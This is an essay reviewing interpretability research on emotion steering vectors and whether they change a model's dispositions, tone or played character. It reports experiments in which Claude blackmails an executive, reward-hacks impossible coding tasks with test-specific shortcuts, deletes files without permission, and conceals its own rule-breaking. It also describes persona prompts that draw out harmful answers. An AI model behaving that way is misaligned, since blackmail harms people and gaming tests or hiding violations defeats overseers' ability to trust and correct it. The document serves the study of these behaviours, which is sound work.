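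Steering with the "anger" vector at moderate strength increased the rate of blackmail, but at high strength the model instead told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. A vector that only made blackmail more likely should not have had this effect, and the behaviour resembles that of a person too angry to be strategic. But strong steering can also damage a model's ability to plan, which might produce the same behaviour. In either case, a researcher who recorded only the blackmail rate might wrongly conclude that extreme anger had made the model safer.

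Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because it removed some hesitation. A single pleasant–unpleasant axis can't explain why weakening one unpleasant emotion, nervousness, had the same effect as strengthening another, desperation. The blackmail results therefore suggest that the particular emotion matters, which partly resolves the doubt about the preference experiment.

### The same cheating with and without the outbursts

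The other case study concerned reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's checks without doing the task. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks with requirements it could not meet honestly. One task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude's first solution was correct but too slow. Claude then noticed that all the tests shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed them but would not work in general.

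The "desperate" reading was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed. Across a suite of such tasks, adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. Writing a program that only works on the test cases is cheating regardless of the model's tone.

Weakening "calm" also made Claude cheat more, and there were clear signs of this in the text. Claude wrote outbursts in capital letters ("WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."), wondered aloud whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebrated when the tests passed. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the text showed no emotion and the reasoning looked composed and methodical.

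This dissociation counts against the view that steering changes only the tone of the output. It also counts against the weaker view that steering affects the model's choices only through tone, with the model writing frantic sentences and then continuing as a frantic writer would, by cutting corners. In the composed cases, the model cheats without writing any frantic sentences, even in its visible reasoning.

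The token check sharpens the contrast. The "calm" vector works directly against "desperate" and some swear words, so weakening it should favour them, and outbursts are not very surprising. The "desperate" vector directly favours "desperate" and "urgent", but in the composed cases the model cheated without this effect showing in its wording. Surface acting would have changed the display and left the behaviour as it was. The composed cheats look more like the suppressors in Gross's experiment, who kept a straight face while their underlying reaction stayed just as strong, although nobody had told the model to hide anything.

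The strength of this evidence depends on whether the model cheated while sounding composed more often under "desperate" steering than without it. A model that sometimes cheats without steering will probably sound composed in some of those cases anyway. The overall increase in cheating makes an increase in composed cheating plausible, but a report of "some cases" isn't enough to establish it.

The result also doesn't rule out that unemotional words contributed to the cheating. A sentence like "these tests only check one kind of list" can lead to a cheat as easily as a panicked one, and the vector may have made such sentences more likely. If the unsteered model cheated as often as the steered model after reading the steered model's calm reasoning, the text would be enough to explain the choice from that point on.

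### Desperation, or a situation with no way out

Peiris reads the same dissociation as evidence against functional emotions. If desperation drove the cheating, Peiris argues, strengthening it should have produced visibly desperate behaviour. Peiris proposes instead that the model represents situations, such as an agent running out of options. On this view, because people describe such situations in emotional language, a vector built from stories about desperation picks up part of the model's representation of the situation and works as a proxy for it.

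The argument from the missing outbursts is weak. People often do desperate things while speaking calmly, and Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions by their influence on both expression and behaviour but don't require the two to appear together every time. Peiris also says at one point that the "desperate" steering changed the tone but not the outcome, which is almost the reverse of what happened.

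The proxy idea is a more serious objection. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that details of the story settings may have partly contaminated their vectors. Peiris thinks the problem is more fundamental, because any method that starts from human emotion words will find directions that match those words, whether or not the model organises its processing around emotions. In the coding tasks, both accounts predict that activation of the "desperate" vector will rise with each failure and fall when the model finds a way to pass, even a dishonest one.

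Both also accept that steering changes choices, so the proxy idea does not make the effect cosmetic in every case, but it does limit where steering should work. Adding "calm" would reduce cheating only where calm usually goes with having good options. Elsewhere the model could sound calmer and still act like an agent with no good options, which would be surface acting. Peiris suggests applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which Claude Mythos Preview covered up its own rule-breaking. Anthropic had examined these episodes with other tools and found active internal features for concealment and strategic manipulation. If the emotion readings did not change while those features were active, something important to the model's conduct would lie outside the emotions.

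### From added vectors to natural ones

The steering results all show that adding a vector can change what the model does, but not that the same representations influence its choices when nobody is steering. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that successful steering identifies a control handle. They say more evidence is needed to show that the handle corresponds to a variable the model itself computes with, because a vector can mix several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model's normal computation doesn't use.

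They suggest looking for a vector that works across different kinds of input and has specific effects. The emotion vectors meet both criteria fairly well. Sofroniew and colleagues built them from stories about fictional characters, but the vectors also changed the model's stated preferences, its conduct as an email assistant and how honestly it wrote code. The "anger", "nervous" and "desperate" vectors had distinguishable effects on blackmail. A set of unrelated shortcuts would be unlikely to produce all of these results.

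A harder problem is whether the vectors have the same effects at their natural strength. In the preference experiment, the added vector was half as long as a typical activation, and the researchers applied it at several layers. At natural strength, the evidence is only correlational. The "blissful" vector is more active on activities the model prefers, and the "desperate" vector rises before the model cheats, but something else could cause both the activation and the behavior. For example, repeated failure might raise the "desperate" reading and, separately, leave cheating as the only way to pass. The correlation of 0.85 between unsteered readings and steering effects links the two kinds of evidence only indirectly, and Shih and colleagues found vectors in other tasks that worked only at many times their natural size.

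A more direct test would remove the emotion the model already represents. With v̂ as the "desperate" vector scaled to length one, the intervention would be

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

which takes out the part of the activation that lies along v̂ and adds nothing. If desperation normally contributes to cheating, a model that has just failed ten times should cheat less after this change. Adding "calm" is a different intervention, since it could reduce cheating by introducing an influence that was absent before. In the terms that Joshi and colleagues use, the steering experiments show that more "desperate" is sufficient to raise the rate of cheating. They don't show that it is necessary for the cheating that occurs naturally.

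In later work on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic took real coding sessions, cut them off just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files it had no permission to delete, and let it continue from there. Adding vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" made destructive actions more common. In unsteered sessions, positive emotions were also more active before destructive actions than before the model stopped to think. The two results agree, as one would expect if the vectors affect behavior the same way at natural strength, though the unsteered result is only a correlation.

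This finding counts against the hope that calm would always make a model safer. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions incline the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and deliberate. This explanation is reasonable and recalls Gross's warning about unrealistic reappraisal. But Peiris objects that if desperation leads to cheating and frustration prevents destruction, researchers can fit the theory to almost any result by naming a different emotion. The objection is a strong one against explanations that researchers give after seeing the results. They could answer it by stating in advance which emotion should change which choice, and in what situation.

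### Whether the states are emotions

James Gross, whose experiments separated reappraisal from suppression, doubts that Claude has functional emotions. Goldenberg and Gross argue that emotions both interpret a situation and reorganise how a person processes it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and prepares the body to act. The Tylenol result and others like it suggest that Claude does some of this interpreting. But a given emotion produces variable patterns of activity in human brains, so Goldenberg and Gross think a single consistent vector for fear looks more like a learned concept than an emotional state. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) takes a similar position. It accepts that steering changes preferences and misaligned behaviour, and treats this as evidence about emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

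Whether a steering vector is labelled an emotion or a concept matters less for dispositions than for a theory of emotion, because a concept can also change what a model is inclined to do. The demand for reorganised processing is still useful, because meeting it requires effects beyond the final choice. Goldenberg and Gross hold that Claude shows no such reorganisation, partly because every pass through the network has the same fixed structure. But a fixed structure does not rule it out. A transformer computes how much attention to give each earlier token from its current activations, so an added vector can change what the model attends to. Researchers could measure whether the "afraid" vector draws attention towards the dangerous parts of a prompt, and whether it does so at the strengths that occur without steering.

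## The view that steering only biases the output

On this view, the added vector makes certain words or answers more likely, and the later layers carry that bias through to the output. A steered model might then make the same choice as a desperate model without being in the state that normally leads to it. Similarly, a pupil who copies 56 from a neighbour gives the same answer to 7 × 8 as one who multiplies. The teacher can tell them apart by changing the question to 7 × 9, because the pupil who copied will still write 56.

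People who hold this view can accept that steering changes choices, sometimes a great deal, but they doubt that the change carries over to new situations as a change in disposition would. If a "desperate" vector raises cheating on coding tasks only because it makes shortcuts more likely there, it need not make the model plead for more time or accept a bad bargain.

Shih and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They first built a case where an internal edit gives the model a new state to work from, then compared ordinary steering vectors with that edit.

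### An edit that the model computes from

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, on the state-tracking task, in which the model writes down the current state after each move. Each of the eight states has two visible bits and one hidden bit, so (11, 1) means that all three are 1. The visible bits depend only on which moves have occurred, while the hidden bit also depends on their order. ("Hidden" is a slightly misleading name, since the model prints this bit too.)

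For example, with the states labelled in one consistent way, move Q flips the first visible bit. It also flips the hidden bit when the visible bit goes from 1 to 0. Move W undoes Q by flipping the first visible bit, and the hidden bit too when the visible bit goes from 0 to 1.

Suppose the model has just written (11, 1) and the next move is Q. The first visible bit goes from 1 to 0, the hidden bit flips, and the correct next state is (01, 0). Before the model writes it, the researchers change the activations at the token where the hidden bit stands:

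h′ = h + the part of [mean activation in (11, 0) − mean activation in (11, 1)] that lies in U

Here U is a small set of directions that separate the two values of the hidden bit. The printed token is still 1, but the activations now resemble those of a model that has written 0. If the model uses the edited value, it should apply Q to (11, 0) and write (01, 1).

| | Next state after Q | Next state after W |
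|---|---|---|
| Original state (11, 1) | (01, 0) | (01, 1) |
| Edited state (11, 0) | (01, 1) | (01, 0) |

The model did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, while equally complex edits outside U almost never had this effect.

The W column tests a simpler explanation, that the edit only made the model more likely to write 1 next. If that were true, the model would give the right result after Q and the wrong one after W. Instead, its answers changed with the move. In this move-swap control, the result for the move in the prompt beat the result for the alternative move by 57 percentage points in one version and 68 in the other.

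The researchers also ruled out copying by pasting in an activation from a real text where the model was in the edited state but then received a different move, which led to a different hidden bit. The model followed the move in its current text in 80% and 90% of cases, and the continuation from the source text in the rest. When the model wrote its own trace, the edit often also affected several later states and the final answer, though less reliably in one version than in the other.

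This editable state came from training. The unmodified model, and a model trained on the same moves but only on final answers, responded to the edit at chance level. A probe could read the printed bit perfectly in all three models, so its accuracy didn't show whether a model would compute from the value. This is a reason to be cautious about emotion probes too.

The successful edit, like a calm vector, is a difference between two averages. Steering of this kind can therefore install a state, so the view that steering only biases the output can't be true of every steering vector. Defending that view for a particular vector requires showing what the later layers do with it.

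### Similar answers from a different edit

Shih and colleagues compared this edit with function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translation. To build one, researchers find the attention heads (the parallel units within a layer's attention step) whose outputs most help the model with the task. They average those outputs over prompts that demonstrate the task and add the result to the residual stream.

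On one version of the hidden-bit task, a function vector produced the intended next bit in 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the targeted edit. These success rates don't show whether the two interventions changed the same thing. The function vector's change to the activations was about twice as large as the targeted edit's and pointed in a rather different direction (median cosine similarity 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that hold the hidden bit. Later layers may still have turned this change into the same state, so the comparison only shows that the function vector did not produce that state directly.

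### Steering far beyond the natural size

The researchers then used two language tasks. Qwen2.5-7B had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten worked examples and a query. A shuffled copy of the prompt paired the same answers with the wrong words, so "dog" might appear with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". The shuffled copy no longer demonstrated the task, and the researchers tested which interventions would restore the right answer.

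The reference intervention was patching, which means replacing activations in one run with those from another. At the last token of the shuffled prompt, the researchers put in the activations from the correct prompt, at the steering layer and at every layer after it. Both models then chose the right answer on all 64 prompts. Each of the other interventions got a score relative to this one:

effect = (average gain from the intervention) / (average gain from patching all later layers)

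The gain is how much the log probability of the right answer rises relative to that of a fixed wrong answer. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means as much improvement as the reference.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations at all later layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Correct activation at the steering layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
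| Function vector at its effective size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector for a different task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| The prompt's own natural change, scaled to the same length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The "natural size" is the distance between the model's activations on the correct and the shuffled prompt at the steering layer. Its median was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vectors that worked had lengths of about 211 in Qwen, 77 times the median, and about 20 in Llama, 26 times the median.

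In these two settings, the large function vectors did not work by restoring the model's usual state at that layer. If they had, inserting the exact activation that a correct prompt produces should have worked too, but it had almost no effect there. The vector should also have worked at its natural size, and it didn't.

Comparing vectors of equal length tests whether a vector's direction matters or only its length. In Llama, only the Spanish vector worked, but in Qwen, the vector for a different task did at least as well as the right one. A researcher who had tested only the past-tense vector would have seen a solid effect and might have attributed it to something specific about tense. Emotion steering needs the same control, although the differing effects of the "anger", "nervous" and "desperate" vectors on Claude's blackmail rate already suggest that direction matters there.

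Steering does not seem to work by just adding probability to the answer words at the end, as a crude version of the bias view holds. Shih and colleagues found in a supplementary test, on which they do not rest their conclusions, that adding the vector only after the last layer had almost no effect. The vector's effect depends on later layers acting on it, so the remaining dispute is about what those layers do.

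To test whether the model's layers turn the steering vector into a separate task state, the researchers added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place everything the layers in between had written. If those layers had already formed such a state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases that showed clear steering, early subtraction removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction came late, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama, where comparison vectors had also begun to affect the answer.

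They also tested whether the vector represented something like "give the correct answer". They attached the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment 93% of the time and Llama 70%. But swapping the labels didn't reverse the vector's effect, part of which stayed tied to the same literal label. A "calm" vector with this flaw would make a word such as "no" more likely even where "yes" was the calm choice.

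### How much the comparison proves

The large ratios, 77 and 26, are weaker evidence against steering in general than they seem. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer in each model, and they picked settings where steering had a strong effect, so the ratios don't show what is typical. The difference between the two ratios might also come from the task or the layer rather than the models themselves.

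The one-layer patch changed activations only at the last token. Every earlier token kept its activations from the shuffled prompt, and later layers could still use them. A state spread over several tokens or layers would therefore fail this test even if the model used it. Shih and colleagues acknowledge this, and patching at all later layers did succeed, as one would expect with such a state.

Where the researchers added the vectors may also explain some of the mismatch. The heads that supplied the function vectors appear to be in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but the researchers added the vectors at layers 7 and 8. If the model normally represents the task only in later layers, the correct and shuffled prompts would differ little at layer 7, and patching that layer would have little effect. Adding the vector would then supply a natural signal early, at a strength it may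 need to persist until the layers that use it. That would still be an unusual way to put the model into a state, but it would not bypass the state.

The subtraction test has a similar weakness. In one version of the hidden-bit task, cutting a single attention link at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect of an edit made at layer 12. Subtracting that edit at layer 18 would presumably have undone it too, although it was a real state by every other test. Early subtraction shows that the model still depends on the added vector, which would be true whether the vector is a push towards an answer or a state that later layers haven't used yet.

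These tasks also differ from emotion steering. A past-tense vector has to produce one particular word. An emotion vector is usually an average over whole stories, and researchers often add it at many tokens, so it could affect a state that a single edit at the last token of a prompt would miss. Still, Shih and colleagues' results show that the emotion studies are missing a measurement of how much an actual emotional situation changes the activations at the steering layer. That change may be much smaller than the added vector.

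### Whether an unnatural activation matters

A large vector probably takes the model to activations that no ordinary text produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that other common interventions do too. In a simple example, natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, and a researcher combines the first number of the point (1, 0) with the second number of the point (0, 1). Both points lie on the edge of the circle, but the result, (1, 1), lies outside it, about 1.41 from the center. They found the same kind of departure in real models, including with vectors made from differences between averages.

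Leaving the natural range can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix W, and the added vector v satisfies Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the layer's output is the same as before. But an unnatural activation can also switch on a pathway that ordinary text never uses. The model may then produce the expected behaviour by a route that has nothing to do with how it normally works, or it may acquire other changes that the researcher isn't looking for. Grant and colleagues call such cases pernicious. They add that the harm depends on the claim. Someone who only wants a politer chatbot needn't care which route the politeness takes, but someone who wants to learn about the model's own dispositions does.

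The shape of the model's natural range of activations also matters. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two ways of steering a model on questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. Ordinary steering moves the activations in a straight line, while manifold steering follows the curved surface on which the model's natural activations lie. Manifold steering produced outputs closer to those of an unsteered model. If emotions also lie on a curved surface, steering in a straight line from desperate towards calm could pass through states that are neither.

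In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied how often ordinary steering succeeds by a wrong route. They planted such routes, in the form of hidden pathways, in four language models, the largest with about seven billion weights. The models made simple choices, such as "is" or "are", and "he" or "she". The pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test set and became active only when an edit pushed the model's activations out of range. The researchers then switched the pathways off to identify which successful edits had depended on them.

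The distance between an edited activation and natural ones was a poor guide to whether the edit worked by the right route. In the "he" or "she" task, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. So although Shih and colleagues' vectors were very long, that doesn't prove they worked by a wrong route.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test applied to later layers. It keeps every MLP unit in those layers within the range it shows on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. In the models without planted pathways, at most 0.2% of the successful edits made with differences between averages depended heavily on out-of-range activity. This counts against the idea that simple steering vectors usually work through pathways the model never otherwise uses.

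This result is limited in two ways. First, the edits were at most five times the average natural difference, while Shih and colleagues needed 26 and 77 times, so both results could be correct. Second, the test misses most unnatural combinations of normal activity. With planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the edits that succeeded by the wrong route when individual units left their usual range, but at most 2.6% when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. An emotion vector that works through such a combination would probably pass.

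How a researcher finds the vector matters too. When Liu and Chen used an optimiser to find a direction that would change the "he" or "she" answer, 81% to 100% of its successes went through the planted pathways that drove units out of range. Because optimisation favoured the easiest route, a vector tuned to produce calm answers deserves more suspicion than a plain average over calm texts.

### Different vectors with similar effects

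A related argument is that behaviour can't tell us which direction in the model is responsible for it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the approximation

output scores ≈ original scores + αJv

where J is a matrix that says how the scores for each next token respond to small changes in the activations. If some other vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, because J(v + v₀) = Jv. Suppose the output depended only on the sum of two numbers in the residual stream. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 2) both add 7 to that sum, so no test of the output could say which of them "is" calm. There would be infinitely many others.

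Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on real models by steering Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B for five traits, including politeness and sentiment, and then adding random vectors at right angles to the steering vector. The added vectors had a small average effect on the trait scores (about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations). They then built steering vectors by two different methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54), yet the resulting scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as a striking case of equivalence, but the scores could also be similar because neither vector changed the trait much.

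The argument has other weaknesses. The proof covers only small pushes, for which the approximation holds. The matrix J also changes with the text, so a direction that has no effect in one context may have one in another, which is a serious gap for claims about dispositions. The effect of the extra vector was also not always small. In one test, on the same kind of prompts used to build the steering vector, it shifted the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this shift to noisy classifiers.

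The outputs also differed, which can happen even when two models sound equally polite. In the tests on trait scores, the extra vectors had length one, which may have been small compared with the steering vector. In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the extra vector as long as the steering vector and looked at the scores for every possible next token. Adding it changed those scores 85% to 105% as much as steering had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama.

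So the evidence supports only the claim that quite different vectors can score alike on a coarse measure of tone. This means a calmer output isn't enough to show that researchers have found the model's representation of calm, but it doesn't show that steering is superficial. If v₀ has no effect on anything the model does, then v and v + v₀ change its dispositions equally, and the choice between them makes no practical difference. If v₀ does have an effect, testing the model in a wide enough set of situations should reveal it.

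### Tone without content

Some research on emotional steering aims to change only the tone of a model's output. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, define style as how something is said rather than what is said. To build a steering vector for an emotion such as fear, they averaged a Llama-3 model's activations over Reddit comments expressing that emotion and subtracted the average for the other categories. They added the vector at every layer, using eight strengths from 0 to 0.35.

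In their study, 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings of the resulting texts. At a steering strength of about 0.15, readers noticed more of the intended emotion and still found the text easy to understand. The effect was large for disgust and fear and very small for surprise. This is solid evidence that steering changes the emotion a model displays, because the judges were people rather than another model.

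The study by Diallo and colleagues is weaker evidence that steering changes nothing else. They compare style to a filter laid over the same content, but their readers rated emotional intensity and comprehensibility, not whether the content stayed the same. If steering made an answer about investing one's savings sound fearful and also changed the advice, it would still have counted as a success in the study as long as it was clear.

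Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, came closer to separating the two by training for the separation. They inserted a small network that shifts a model's activations towards a chosen emotion. They trained it to make the word for that emotion more likely than the words for others, while keeping the last layer's activations close to their original values. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B which emotion a text expressed, it named the chosen one 84% of the time, up from 8%.

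This is a very clear example of biasing the output, because the training target was itself a word. It shows that a researcher can change how a model labels emotion without disturbing its other activations much. But Reichman and colleagues designed the method to limit that disturbance, so we can't infer from the result how selective an ordinary emotion vector is. They also didn't test whether steering changed the model's decisions.

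In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) found representations of appraisals inside several models and altered them. Appraisals are people's evaluations of an event, such as whether it was pleasant, whether they could have predicted it and who caused it. Appraisal theory holds that emotions arise from these evaluations. For example, Tak, the lead researcher, says in *ICT Research on Emotionally-Aware AI Accepted to ACL 2025 (Vienna)* (2025) that strengthening the appraisal that a person caused the event themselves shifts the model's output from sadness to guilt.

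Tak says these changes affect only the emotional framing and not the facts or grammar, which sounds like surface acting. But the mechanism looks more like deep acting because it starts with evaluation, an early step in Gross's sequence. Appraisal theory also predicts which emotion should result from each change, much like the known moves in Shih and colleagues' task. When the researchers steered responsibility, the output expressed guilt, as predicted. A push towards particular words explains this less easily than it explains a "guilt" vector producing the word "guilt", although texts about responsibility and guilt share a lot of vocabulary.

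The outcome was still an emotion the model attributed to a situation it had read about. A model may correctly infer that a driver who caused an accident feels guilty without being any more inclined to admit its own mistakes. The same intervention would count against the bias view only if it changed a decision, such as whether the model reports an error that nobody else has noticed.

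## The view that steering changes the character being played

A model that reads about a guilty driver can recognise the guilt without becoming more likely to admit its own mistakes. People who hold the third view would question this contrast between the driver and the model itself, because they think the model is also writing a character when it answers as a helpful assistant. In their view, a steering vector changes that character's traits or which character the model writes, and the choices change because the new character would choose differently.

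Surface acting and deep acting both require a single person with feelings of her own. A model may have no feelings, but the emotional state it gives its character could still determine whether the model sends a threatening email.

### A performer with no part of its own

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a language model playing a character, an idea that later work on AI characters builds on. A developer can turn a language model into a chatbot by starting the conversation with a short script that describes the assistant and includes some sample dialogue. The model then continues the text as such a character plausibly would. If the conversation starts to resemble a love triangle, the model may start playing the rejected lover, a common character in its training texts.

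Unlike an actor, who normally knows the part in advance, a model may not have settled on one character. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to the game of twenty questions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, fails to guess it and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. The chatbot had not settled on one object, and each answer only narrowed the range of possibilities. A conversation similarly leaves open a range of characters, and steering could either alter one of them or change how likely the model is to play each.

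Shanahan and colleagues find no further person with beliefs or goals behind the characters a language model plays. They take little comfort from this, because a model that plays a character with an instinct for survival can do real damage if it has access to email or a bank account. Their argument covers base models, which have only learned to predict text. They leave open whether reinforcement learning blurs the line between the model and its characters, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to an assistant like Claude.

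### How training selects an assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to trained assistants. In this account, a model first learns to simulate many characters, and further training then refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. For instance, models trained to put security flaws into ordinary code have gone on to express a desire to harm people. A person who sabotages code is more likely to have that desire, even though the code itself has no obvious connection with it. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, the wider change doesn't appear, because doing what a user asks isn't evidence of malice.

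This is good evidence for the third view, because a simple push towards certain outputs would not explain why the same code has such different effects. The evidence comes from fine-tuning, but Marks and colleagues also cite a link to activation steering. Researchers found an internal feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strengthened or weakened this kind of misbehaviour when they steered with it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

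Some behaviour fits this view less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent assistant and failing. That may be right, but if every inhuman mistake can be explained as a failed portrayal, very little evidence could count against the view.

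In a summary of their emotion research, Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a method actor, who has to get inside a character's head to play the part well. Stanislavski wanted actors to feel the character's fear themselves, but this comparison requires only that the actor's beliefs about the character's emotions affect the performance. A novelist is a closer match, because she can calmly write a panicking man's terrible decision as long as she remembers that he is panicking.

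### The Assistant's place among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located the Assistant among a model's other characters, then steered models towards and away from it. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including editor and ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 replies. Another model judged which replies played the role, and the researchers averaged the role-playing model's activations over those replies.

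They then looked for the direction along which the averages differed most. It was much the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards and ghosts at the other. The models' default character, the Assistant, was almost at the extreme of the consultants' end. The researchers defined the assistant axis as

v = (mean activation as the Assistant) − (mean activation in the other roles)

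Adding or subtracting this vector changed how the model identified itself. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its own name and described itself as a language model. When steered away from the Assistant, it gave its name as Alex Carter and described more than a decade of experience. Steered the same way in the role of an economist, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Nothing in the vector specifies a birthplace, so the model must have made up biographical details to suit the role. A defender of the output-bias view could reply that the vector only made "I am a language model" less likely, and that the rest followed from the words already written.

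Lu and colleagues also used 1,100 prompts that told the models to play someone willing to help with harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the requests without the role. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers, and the models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless response.

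Constant steering can damage a model's abilities, so the researchers also tried a gentler method, activation capping. With v scaled to length one and a threshold τ, it sets

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. If the model's reading along the axis is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the reading falls to 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v, which brings the reading back to 5. In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

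The axis measures how far a character is from the Assistant but gives little information about what the character is like. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. A model's position on the axis after one reply correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it then complied with a harmful request.

When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with personality traits, "calm" was at the same end as "conscientious" and "methodical", where they would expect the Assistant to be. Adding a calm vector may therefore partly push the model towards the Assistant. If that is also true of Claude, "calm" might have reduced blackmail by restoring a character that Anthropic had trained not to blackmail, whatever its mood. Researchers could check this by adding the calm vector while holding the model's position on the assistant axis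 fixed.

### Whose emotion the vectors follow

Claude's emotion vectors seem to keep track of what each character feels, as a novelist does. Sofroniew and colleagues used eight prompts to separate the user's emotion from the reply's. Readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with readings at the last token before the reply, and the later readings predicted the reply better. The reading for "loving" rose between the two points in all eight cases, even when the user complained that the last response had been useless. This small sample suggests that the vectors switch from the user's emotion to the assistant's when the turn changes.

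The switch also occurs when neither speaker is Claude. In dialogues between a human and an AI, the researchers found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another, nearly perpendicular, for the emotion of the other party. Relabeling the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave very similar directions. When Claude writes a story, the vectors track the emotions of the story's character and may return to tracking Claude's at the end. So the researchers found no representation used only for Claude's emotions, though they may have missed one. This is evidence against the idea that the vectors act on feelings that belong to the model itself, but not against the idea that they influence its choices.

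Sometimes the vectors don't match anyone's feelings. In another version of the Tylenol test, the user felt great after taking 8,000 milligrams and wanted more, yet the "terrified" reading rose while the model was still processing the message. A novelist can likewise know that a character is in danger before the character does. But if the vector can reflect danger that nobody in the scene feels, adding "terrified" might change how the model represents the situation rather than anyone's mood. This is close to Peiris's proposal that the vectors stand for situations.

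*World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the story test with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averages of these lists could also identify the emotion in new stories, even when the story never named it. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest contains many words that often occur near "desperate". Decoding an emotion from a story is therefore weak evidence that a model represents a character's state.

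The evidence about speakers is harder to explain as an average over words. Such an average ignores word order, so it is the same whether Ann is calm and Bob is afraid or the other way round. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude texts about two people with different emotions. When the text referred back to one of them, that person's emotion became active again in the later layers while the other's stayed low, so the model must have linked each emotion to a person.

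### How long the emotion lasts

If the vectors follow the current speaker, the model needs some other way to track how a character felt ten paragraphs ago. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with two versions of a prompt in which a user says their marriage has been really "hard" or really "good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the early layers, the two versions differed mainly at the changed word. In the later layers, a small difference in the "happy" reading lasted through the party description and became much larger just before the reply.

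The researchers also looked for a more constant signal of emotion. They trained a probe on dialogues in which a speaker had a known emotion but might hide it or talk about something else. On new dialogues of the same kind, the probe picked the right emotion from fifteen options 76% of the time when the speaker was hiding it and 39% when the topic was neutral, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers doubted that they had found a lasting mood. More likely, the model retrieves this information from earlier tokens when needed.

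A model's position on the assistant axis also seems to depend on the current text. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. They conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. But they acknowledge that this message also reflects the conversation so far, and some conversations did produce a gradual drift. Models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code and moved away from it when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed the models about their own consciousness.

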